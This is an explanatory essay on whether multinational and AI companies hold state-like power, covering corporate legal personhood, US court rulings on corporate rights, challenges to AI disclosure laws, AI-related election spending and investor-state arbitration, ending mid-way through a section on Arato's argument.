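# Corporate Power, States and Market Incentives in the Governance of Transformative Technologies

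## What does it mean to say a company has the power of a state?

A transformative technology changes how a whole economy works, as the steam engine and electricity did and as many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do. Governing such a technology means deciding who may build it, what precautions they must take and who pays when something goes wrong. Governments have traditionally made those decisions through national law or treaties. But multinational firms, companies that own or control operations in more than one country, usually through subsidiaries, own much of the technology.

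According to the corporate power argument, multinational firms have acquired powers that once belonged only to states, largely through court rulings and legal doctrine. The market incentive argument is about remedies. Its supporters think companies will adopt safety measures (any method, test or practice that lowers the chance or size of harm) when those measures earn a return on investment. They also think this approach is more likely to work than international agreements, which tend to be slow and weak.

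The arguments are connected. How much a company earns from a safety measure depends partly on rules about fines, lawsuits and disclosure. If companies can block or rewrite those rules, they partly shape their own market incentives, and relying on those incentives becomes risky. So it matters how much power companies have, and the phrase "the power of a state" is too vague to settle that question.

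### Legal persons and other people's losses

Legal personality means that the law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts, sue and hold rights. *Beyond the State-Centric Binary* (Alsudais, 2026) traces the modern concept to the English East India Company of 1600 and the Dutch East India Company of 1602. Under the older law of partnerships, a partner could withdraw his money at will, which often dissolved the business and made partnerships unsuitable for financing long voyages to Asia. Government charters instead created an artificial person that kept the investors' capital until the company was wound up.

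Limited liability is a separate idea, and it became generally available in Britain only in 1855. It means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. In a multinational firm it also protects the parent company, because each subsidiary is a legal person and the parent is its shareholder. Suppose a subsidiary with $50 million in assets poisons a river and does $400 million of damage. Even if a court takes everything the subsidiary has, the victims will be $350 million short. The parent loses only its investment in the subsidiary, unless a court finds the parent itself at fault.

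Economists would count that $350 million as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the company's accounts. A factory that legally dirties the river a little every year imposes one on everybody downstream, even without an accident or a bankruptcy. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a laboratory publishes a safety technique that helps its competitors' customers. Governments can make a company bear its external costs through a pollution tax, a fine or a right for victims to sue, but a company with enough influence over those rules can leave the costs with the people outside the transaction.

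### Five tests

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) collects several definitions of state power. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as "the monopoly over the legitimate use of force". No technology company has such a monopoly, so none would have the power of a state by this definition. The political scientist Robert Rotberg measures a state's capacity by how well it delivers public goods such as security, health care and education. This definition is too broad, because it would attribute some state capacity to a private bus company that runs a decent service.

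Quasi-state power is a company's ability to do what normally only states do. Five abilities cover most of what people mean by it: making binding rules, using force, taxing, winning recognition from other states, and refusing governments' orders. Checking for each ability separately is more useful than judging state power as a whole.

The English East India Company is the standard historical case of a company with the power of a state, and a strong one. Its first charter let it make by-laws and punish offenders with fines and prison. A charter of 1661 added the power to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal. By the nineteenth century, as Singh and Reuel note, the company had a private army and a governance structure, and it collected taxes. It also signed treaties with Indian rulers. Cutler (2001),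 in *Critical reflections on the Westphalian assumptions of international law and organization*, writes that chartered companies historically had some legal capacities in international law. Yet even this company held much of its power by government grant and was not immune from government control. Parliament began to regulate its rule in India in 1773 and transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858.

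**Making rules.** A modern multinational does best on this test. Social media companies decide what billions of people may post, and Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, writes in her 2023 book *Digital Empires* that many regulators have largely abdicated these decisions to them. In 2011, for example, YouTube removed a video of a thirteen-year-old boy killed in the Syrian war because its policy prohibited showing dead bodies. Whoever posted the video wanted to shock the world into paying attention.

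Meta has even set up an Oversight Board to hear appeals. D'Cunha is presumably referring to this board when he writes, in *A State in the disguise of a Merchant*, that one technology giant has its own "supreme court". Susana Coroado, who studies the regulation of these companies, gives a less grand explanation in her project summary for Forum Transregionale Studien's *Goliath vs Leviathan*, where she describes companies imitating the organisation of states to gain public legitimacy and avoid outside regulation.

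Cohen (2024) observes in *Who's Rulin' Who?* that users cannot bargain over platform rules and that courts could not plausibly review every removal. But the heaviest penalty a platform can impose is exclusion from its own service. In the United States, platforms also owe much of their freedom to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability for what their users post. Bradford stressed in an interview with Hendrix (2023) that lawmakers can still rewrite such laws, though Congress has been unable or unwilling to do so.

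**Using force.** Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, comes closest to a modern case. Political scientist Ian Bremmer recounts in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (GZERO Media, 2025) that SpaceX put Ukraine online within days of the Russian invasion in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval assets. He refused, fearing escalation, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer calls this a state-like power, which seems right up to a point. Musk used no force himself, but he withheld coverage that Ukraine needed for its attack, much as a government might refuse to export arms. That kind of power lasts while the customer has no other supplier and the company's home government leaves the decision to the company.

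The analogy between companies and states is weak when it comes to taxation. A software developer may well feel that Apple's commission on App Store sales is a tax, but the developer can avoid it by giving up sales to iPhone owners, though it would lose revenue. Nobody can opt out of income tax that way. States do tax companies, and Bradford describes European governments insisting on their right to tax some of the revenue that American technology companies generate in Europe.

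**Recognition.** International law, Cutler explains, treats states as "subjects" and companies as "objects". A company's rights and duties come from states, and only states can enforce them. She thinks this doctrine is out of date because companies act as subjects in practice. Some recent diplomacy is consistent with her view. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the European Union's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022. Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return* (2026), contrasts this with the early 1990s, when the scholar Susan Strange observed companies keeping de facto embassies in Brussels and Washington. Alsudais finds, however, that multinationals still lack formal status in international law, although they have substantial rights under particular treaties, including the right to take governments to arbitration, and many national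 constitutions also protect them.

Whether a company can refuse a government's order depends greatly on which government gives it. When the Chinese government brought antitrust cases against Alibaba and Meituan, both companies immediately accepted responsibility, paid fines and contributed money toward the state's strategic goals, according to a review of Bradford's book in Review of Democracy (2024). Foreign companies give in too. Apple keeps its Chinese users' data in a centre in Guiyang, where state employees manage it. In 2021, Apple and Google gave in to the Russian government and removed an app that allies of the opposition leader Aleksei Navalny had designed to coordinate protest voting.

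In 2024, Musk's social network X openly defied orders in Brazil to remove content. The Supreme Court responded by banning X from the country, as Tuchtfeld (2025) describes in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*. The company gave in, and the court lifted the ban that October. Khomyanin and Prüfer (2025) use the episode as the case study for a series of game-theoretic models, mathematical descriptions of how parties with different interests respond to each other. In these models, a company's economic power turns into political power when a government comes to depend on its investment. Relying on digital infrastructure is especially risky because the owner can withdraw a service at short notice. By that reasoning, Brazil could do without a social network but would have been much more reluctant to lose a satellite link that its army relied on.

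When American companies have resisted their own government, they have mostly done so in court. Microsoft spent most of a decade caught between American officials who wanted personal data from its European servers and European regulators who told it not to hand the data over. But a company that sues is acting as a citizen would, and accepts the court's authority. Tuchtfeld thinks even this resistance gave way in 2025 to "anticipatory obedience" toward the Trump administration. That now looks too sweeping, since the AI developer Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the military use of its models.

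### Why companies look bigger than countries

Popular claims about quasi-state power often start from one of two flawed comparisons between a company's size and a country's gross domestic product (GDP). The first uses market value. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia's market value was just below Germany's yearly GDP and just above Japan's. Apple's was between the GDPs of Japan and India, and Amazon's was between those of Canada and Brazil. The second, which is older, ranks companies' annual sales alongside countries' GDP.

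Total sales count some output more than once. GDP counts only the value that each producer adds, which is its sales minus what it bought from other producers. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, but total sales come to $4 because the flour is counted twice.

A firm with $600 billion of sales and $450 billion of purchased inputs adds $150 billion of value. Its sales are a fifth larger than the GDP of a country with a $500 billion economy, but its value added is less than a third of that GDP. Comparing sales with GDP overstates size most for retailers, since other companies made most of what they sell.

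Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is misleading for a different reason. Market value is the price of all a company's shares on a given day, so it reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, whereas GDP measures the output of a single year.

Bradford's figures for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2020 show how much a company's apparent size depends on the measure used. The five together had revenue of over $1 trillion, income of $197 billion and a market value of $7.5 trillion, about 38 times their income. Their value added, which includes wages as well as profits, must lie between their income and their revenue. Comparing the $7.5 trillion with a country's GDP would therefore overstate the companies' size several times over.

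Even comparisons of like with like can be startling. In 2021, the combined market value of Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon exceeded that of all the companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which numbered over 2,000.

A company's size is a poor guide to its power. Size matters mostly through what it lets a company buy, such as lobbying and the 770 startups that Bradford says the five companies acquired over three decades. Dependence is probably a better measure. Bosoer reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65% of the world market for cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over the internet) in 2024. A government that runs its services on these companies' computers has a practical reason to be careful with the companies, whatever its GDP.

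### Rivals of the state, or dependants?

Bremmer made the best-known case that technology companies rival states in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article. As he summarised it in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, states have been the main drivers of world affairs for nearly 400 years, and the internet could end that system. In one future he sketched, companies replace governments as the principal sovereigns of a digital order.

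A response in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* pointed out that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, but companies cannot do the same to governments. Singh and Reuel quote a working paper by Coroado, published by re:constitution (2023), a European fellowship programme. In the quoted passage, she does not expect large technology companies to replace states, because their economic power does not necessarily aim to replace political power and may not be able to. But she adds that such wealth might let companies "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power".

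Bradford puts more weight on how much companies and governments need each other. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, she argues that American technology companies expanded abroad with the full backing of their government, which kept regulation light at home and pressed other countries to do the same. Governments want these companies for growth, surveillance and competition with rival powers. Washington hesitates to regulate its own firms heavily because it fears falling behind China. The European Union can set rules for foreign companies only as long as staying in Europe costs them less than leaving. Bradford concludes that neither side will win outright and that companies will not escape government regulation. But she also told Hendrix that the companies are ultimately "the true digital empires", and in her book she treats a defeat of the United States and the EU by technology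 companies as a realistic possibility.

Cohen objects that Bradford treats state sovereignty as "challenged but essentially unchanged" when private technology has been reshaping how governing works. Singh and Reuel object to the idea that states and companies are in a contest, because each can strengthen the other. States subsidise AI companies and shield them from antitrust action, and companies supply states with surveillance and military tools.

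The dispute has narrowed since 2021. Bremmer conceded in 2025 that frontier technologies "can't scale without state support", and he now says some technology leaders who wanted to escape the state are trying to capture it. Cohen (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025) likewise sees technology oligarchs reworking American institutions of finance and public administration to gain more direct control over them. If Cohen is right, Coroado's doubt about whether companies seek political power looks dated, at least for a few very rich owners. Coroado's warning about capture holds up better. There is considerable evidence that companies influence governments, but little that they are replacing them.

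A company doesn't need an army to weaken a rule that would penalise carelessness, so influence alone is enough to cause difficulty for the market incentive argument. For example, Kausche and Weiss's *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law meant to constrain large online platforms, ended up legitimising their position as gatekeepers of the internet. In their account, the companies were already indispensable providers of essential services and presented themselves as responsible and neutral, which let them quietly shape the options available to policymakers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe’s Resistance to Big Tech Matters for the Future of Democracy*, dominant technology firms and the United States government have since campaigned together to undermine the Act, arguing that regulation amounts to censorship.

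## How have national courts given companies rights against governments?

A company that fails to stop a rule in the legislature can still challenge it in court by arguing that the rule violates the company's own constitutional rights. This works better in the United States than almost anywhere else, which matters because most leading AI developers are American. The US Constitution doesn't mention companies, but judges extended its protections to them clause by clause over about two centuries.

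### Property first, then politics

In 1816, New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn Dartmouth College, a private college with a royal charter, into a state university under public control. The old trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. After that, a state could not rewrite an existing corporation's charter without its consent. Justice Joseph Story noted in a separate opinion, however, that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and many legislatures soon began to do so.

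The most famous of these cases, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), concerned a California property tax. The state let individuals, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to protect formerly enslaved people, forbids states to deny any "person" due process or the equal protection of the laws, and the Southern Pacific argued that it too was a person entitled to equal treatment. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad only because state assessors had wrongly included the value of its fences, so the case decided much less than people think.

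The case is famous for a statement in its headnote, a summary that the court reporter, Bancroft Davis, placed above the opinion. According to Davis, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the lawyers began that all the justices thought the equal protection clause applied to corporations. A headnote has no legal force, and Waite had let Davis decide whether to mention the remark. But within three years, Justice Stephen Field was citing the case as if it had settled the question. States now had to be ready to defend in federal court any tax or regulation that treated companies worse than individuals.

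Between 1868 and 1912, the Supreme Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of corporations and 28 on the rights of African Americans, according to *We the Corporations* (2018) by Adam Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The figures come from Charles Wallace Collins, a lawyer who tried in 1912 to list every case the Court had decided under the amendment. Of the 604 he found, 52% concerned companies and under 5% concerned Black Americans, a ratio of 11 to 1. Another pair of numbers in circulation, 288 against 19 for the years 1890 to 1910, gives 15 to 1. These counts include cases that companies lost, and the Court upheld most of the state laws it reviewed. Collins was also a Southern opponent of the amendment, and the lopsided totals suited his argument that it had failed.

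For most of the next century, company rights mainly concerned property, with newspaper publishers as the chief exception. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) then established that states could not bar ordinary companies from spending money on referendum campaigns. Massachusetts had made such spending a crime unless the vote materially affected the company's business. Two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a majority of five, asked whether the First Amendment protects speech about a tax referendum, rather than whether companies have the same speech rights as people. The First Amendment plainly does protect such speech, and Powell concluded that the speech doesn't lose protection because a company is paying for it.

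*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) did the same for candidate elections. A nonprofit corporation wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries, when federal law banned corporate spending on broadcasts that named a candidate. Five justices struck down the ban. Legislatures could no longer stop companies or unions from spending their own money for or against candidates, independently of the campaigns. The Court kept the ban on direct corporate gifts to federal candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to political groups that only spend independently, known as super PACs, and ruled that donors could give them unlimited sums.

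### Data and feeds as speech

The next two cases matter more directly for technology companies. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling drug companies records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, unless the doctor agreed. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck the law down by six votes to three, treating the creation and sharing of information as speech. Legislatures could no longer assume that courts would treat a rule about selling data as ordinary commercial regulation, especially if it singled out particular buyers or uses. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the decision would invite judges to second-guess everyday economic rules.

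*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how the largest social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Without striking down either law, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views. The majority left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to what users click on. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that it would apply if a company simply handed the decisions to an AI tool.

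In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting personalised feeds. The judge found that Google, Meta and TikTok had failed to show that the law infringed their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

### When can a government make a company talk?

Much of American AI safety law consists of disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish their safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law restricts what developers may build. But the First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it, so companies can challenge even a modest duty to publish in court.

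The outcome depends largely on which of three tests the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them roughly as follows.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what a speaker says, unless a lower test applies | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
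| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, and the state disciplined him for leaving out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court agreed that Ohio could require him to include this fact, since an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding it. For decades, courts usually applied this lenient standard to factual disclosures required of businesses, including cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat came from.

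A judge faced with a disclosure law first asks whether the required statement is commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that proposes a sale, but courts disagree about what else it includes. If the statement is not commercial speech, the judge applies strict scrutiny and will probably strike down the law. If it is, the judge asks whether the statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, and usually applies *Zauderer* if so and *Central Hudson* if not. Some judges would apply *Zauderer* only to laws that correct misleading advertising, though Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view.

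*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the second question much harder for governments. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies in very different industries then argued that the disclosures required of them were controversial too.

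The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled both for and against companies challenging laws that require warnings or reports. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, because the warning took no side in a heated political dispute. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to two California laws about online services. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children.

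Sokhansanj and Arnold see an implicit distinction in these rulings. Judges tend to accept laws that require a company to state how its product works, but they are warier of laws that require it to express a judgement about harm or criticise its own product. This is a problem for AI safety law, because the judgement about harm is often the most useful part of a disclosure. If courts keep to this distinction, SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework looks fairly secure, because the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies. A duty to describe catastrophic risks looks more vulnerable to challenge, because it resembles the requirement to report on risks to children that the court blocked.

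### xAI's challenge in California

The first big test concerns a milder law, California's AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including the data's sources, the rough number of data points and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

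xAI argues that California's AB2013 is too vague and forces the company to speak. It also makes a trade-secret claim. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) identifies the basis of that claim as the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The claim has some support, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. In the same case, however, the Court held that Monsanto had no claim over pesticide data it had submitted knowing the government could disclose them.

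On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Before relying on a model's answers, for instance, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. xAI said the law was really meant to root out bias in its models. Bernal replied that the talk of bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law was aimed at influencing what models produce.

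The judge then chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, even though he was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. He noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning eventually but had not shown that it was likely to. California won the ruling but lost some ground on the legal standard, which other states will also face.

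xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, appealed. It wants strict scrutiny. If the Ninth Circuit agreed and found that AB 2013 failed the test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. He worries more about delay, with companies repeatedly asking courts to pause AI laws while models become more capable. The company repeated its request to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports.

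Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. A brief described on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page argues that AI companies act as gatekeepers of information about their own systems, and that disclosure laws help users decide for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the disclosure law, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). But a single company can bring a case, and a broad ruling against the law would free the others from it too. xAI had the federal government's support in Colorado, where the company and the US Justice Department both challenged the state's AI law in the spring of 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

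### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Rules about a model's output raise a different problem from disclosure laws, which concern what a company says about its model. The best-known case on this problem is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, which asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as it protects songs and video games.

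In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, is speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about expression that nobody chose. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other judges.

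Relying heavily on it would be unwise. An AI company could argue that its staff make many expressive choices when they train a model to adopt a certain tone or refuse certain requests. If higher courts accept that argument, a law limiting what chatbots may say to children would probably face strict scrutiny, and developers would have a strong defence in at least some lawsuits over harm.

### Safety techniques as legal defences

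Companies can also design their systems to limit a law's reach. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) use a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing companies were designing software around copyright law. Mechanisms of avoidance lower the expected cost of an existing law, for example by making violations harder to detect, while mechanisms of change make the future law more favourable. Wu mostly had lobbying in mind as a mechanism of change, but Yew and Judge think that safety techniques can also serve as one.

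End-to-end encryption is their clearest example of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy, but also avoids the cost of answering subpoenas for the contents and deciding what to remove. Similarly, Google told European officials working on the draft AI Act that developers who prioritized privacy-enhancing techniques would find it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

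Yew and Judge illustrate change with evaluations, the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is. In response to a proposed California safety law in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the "nascency" of this science was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Developers do much of the research needed to advance the science, so this argument gives them some say over when regulation becomes appropriate.

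Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and they don't need to show bad faith. Encryption does protect messages, and immature tests are a poor basis for detailed rules. Their evidence shows that companies have an incentive to use safety techniques this way, and that some have made the arguments in public, but not how often the incentive decides what a company builds. Still, it complicates the market incentive argument, because part of what a company gains from a safety measure may be less regulation, which doesn't indicate how much harm the measure prevents.

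### Did the right to spend buy AI policy?

The 2026 midterm elections were a test of whether political spending rights let AI companies buy policy. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

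The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Bellotti* had opened this kind of campaign to company money.

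High win rates in previous elections had made this sort of spending look more powerful than it was. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed a 92% success rate this year. Many of the candidates it backed were going to win anyway. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were really contested.

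The groups that favoured stronger AI safeguards did better, but their success is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems. Public First, their main network, backed Democrats who won and Republicans who mostly lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that national swing. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though voters may well care about an issue without changing their vote over it.

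AI-focused groups on the pro-safety side also outspent the industry's side in these races, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in Gage's figures. Much of the safety money came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic made more direct use of the rights in *Citizens United* than the donors named above, because they gave as individuals, who have been free to spend without limit since 1976. Spending more did not guarantee a win either. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a New York House seat to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

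This evidence suggests that being free to spend does not guarantee a group the policy it wants, though it might still give the group some influence. White says that much of the leverage these groups have in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and fear can stop a bill without anyone losing an election. Money also buys access. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet local campaigners when the office knew the campaigners were donors.

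Hashim expects the fear to fade now, and thinks Congress will probably pass a strong AI law in early 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The law would need President Trump's signature. Any developer that objected could then challenge it in court, and the election would not have changed the developer's constitutional rights.

### Whose rights are they?

Defenders of company rights argue that a government can often silence or punish people by attacking the organisation through which they act. In 1934, Louisiana's legislature, which Huey Long controlled, put a special tax on the advertising revenue of the state's larger newspapers, nearly all of which opposed him. The publishers were companies, and they could fight the tax only because the Supreme Court treated them as having rights. The Court struck the tax down in 1936. Two decades later, Alabama demanded the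 membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group that was also a corporation, and the Court let it refuse. Anthropic also relied on the First Amendment in 2026, when it accused the Pentagon of retaliating against it for its views.

Critics reply that these people already have rights of their own. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in *Citizens United* that in a large company, managers decide what to say and shareholders pay for it whether they agree or not. In *Bellotti*, Justice William Rehnquist had argued that states give companies perpetual life and limited liability to help them in business, and may reasonably fear the same advantages in politics. The law also treats shareholders inconsistently. Courts hold that shareholders are separate from a subsidiary that poisons a river and owe nothing, but they disregard that separation when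 a company wants to speak and consider the people in it instead.

Winkler's history supports this. He finds that the Court has mostly justified company rights by appealing to the rights of the company's members, and much less often by calling the company a person. If so, abolishing corporate personhood, a popular proposal among critics of *Citizens United*, would leave much of the reasoning intact. It would also have drawbacks. Alvarez (2011) points out in *Are Corporations "Subjects" of International Law?* that American companies can sue and enjoy constitutional protections, but can also be sued, taxed and convicted of crimes. He considers the debate over whether companies are "subjects" of international law a distraction at best.

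It seems more sensible to decide separately for each right whether companies have it, and American courts sometimes do. Since 1906, companies have had no privilege against self-incrimination, so they can't refuse to hand over records on the grounds that the records would incriminate them. In 2011, the Supreme Court held unanimously that AT&T had no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. The case for company rights is strong when a government punishes a newspaper for its opinions, but much weaker when a developer wants to avoid disclosing roughly where its training data came from.

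### The European contrast

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with 46 member states, protects companies more explicitly than the US Constitution does. Its first protocol guarantees the peaceful enjoyment of possessions to "every natural or legal person". The European Court of Human Rights has extended other rights to companies, including free expression in 1990 and, in 2002, some protection against searches of business premises. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay almost €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, mainly over unfair tax penalties, but Russia has not paid.

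But most of these rights come with explicit limits. A government may restrict expression when the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting health or other people's rights, and the Strasbourg court gives governments more freedom to restrict commercial speech. A duty to publish facts about a product would therefore probably be easier to defend there than in California. The difference from American law is clearest for political spending. In 2013, the court upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, accepting that wealthy groups could otherwise distort public debate. Three years earlier, the majority in *Citizens United* had rejected almost the same argument.

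## How do investment treaties let companies sue and bind states?

Investment treaties give companies rights against foreign governments, whereas a constitution binds only its own government. A country's people can amend their constitution, but its legislature cannot rewrite a treaty on its own. The sums at stake can also be much larger. In the same month of 2014 as the European human rights judgment over Yukos, arbitrators acting under an energy treaty awarded the oil company's majority shareholders $50 billion. That is still the largest award under an investment treaty, according to *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), a review by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency. Russia has fought the award in the courts of several countries instead of paying.

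### From treaty to payment

Most investment treaties are bilateral, with each government promising to protect the other's investors. The two most important promises are not to expropriate an investment without compensation and to give investors "fair and equitable treatment", a phrase that many treaties leave undefined. Investors invoke fair and equitable treatment in about 85% of the cases for which UNCTAD has information. When they win, this is the promise that tribunals most often find the government has broken.

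Foreign investors enforce these promises through investor-state arbitration, in which they sue a government before a private tribunal. Suppose a Dutch company builds a power station abroad and the host government cancels its licence. The company gives notice, waits out a negotiating period and files a claim. It doesn't need permission from the Dutch government, and under most treaties it doesn't have to try the local courts first. The host government can't refuse to take part, because it consented to arbitration when it signed the treaty.

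Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and the two sides or an outside body choose a third. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank, administers many cases. The tribunal decides whether the treaty covers the company and its investment, then whether the government broke the treaty and, if so, how much it owes. There is no ordinary appeal. An ICSID committee can annul an award for a few serious faults, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers, but not simply because the tribunal got the law wrong.

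Tribunals order governments to pay compensation but don't strike down laws. The sums can be large because they often include lost future profits. If a new rule cuts a plant's profit by $8 million a year for the remaining 20 years of its contract, the lost profits total $160 million. Money due later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 10% a year the claim comes to about $68 million.

If the government doesn't pay, the ICSID Convention requires its member states to enforce the award as if their own courts had made it. The New York Convention has similar rules for other awards. The company can therefore pursue the government's commercial property in many countries, but not embassies or most other property with a public function. Few international obligations are this easy to enforce. At the World Trade Organization, a company has to persuade its own government to bring the case.

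### Arato's argument

Arato (2015) argues in *Corporations as Lawmakers* that multinational companies can now write international law through their contracts with governments, as well as enforce rights that states have given them. No treaty explicitly gives companies the power to write law. Arato attributes it to three changes in legal doctrine, made largely by tribunals interpreting vague treaty language, that matter much more together than separately.

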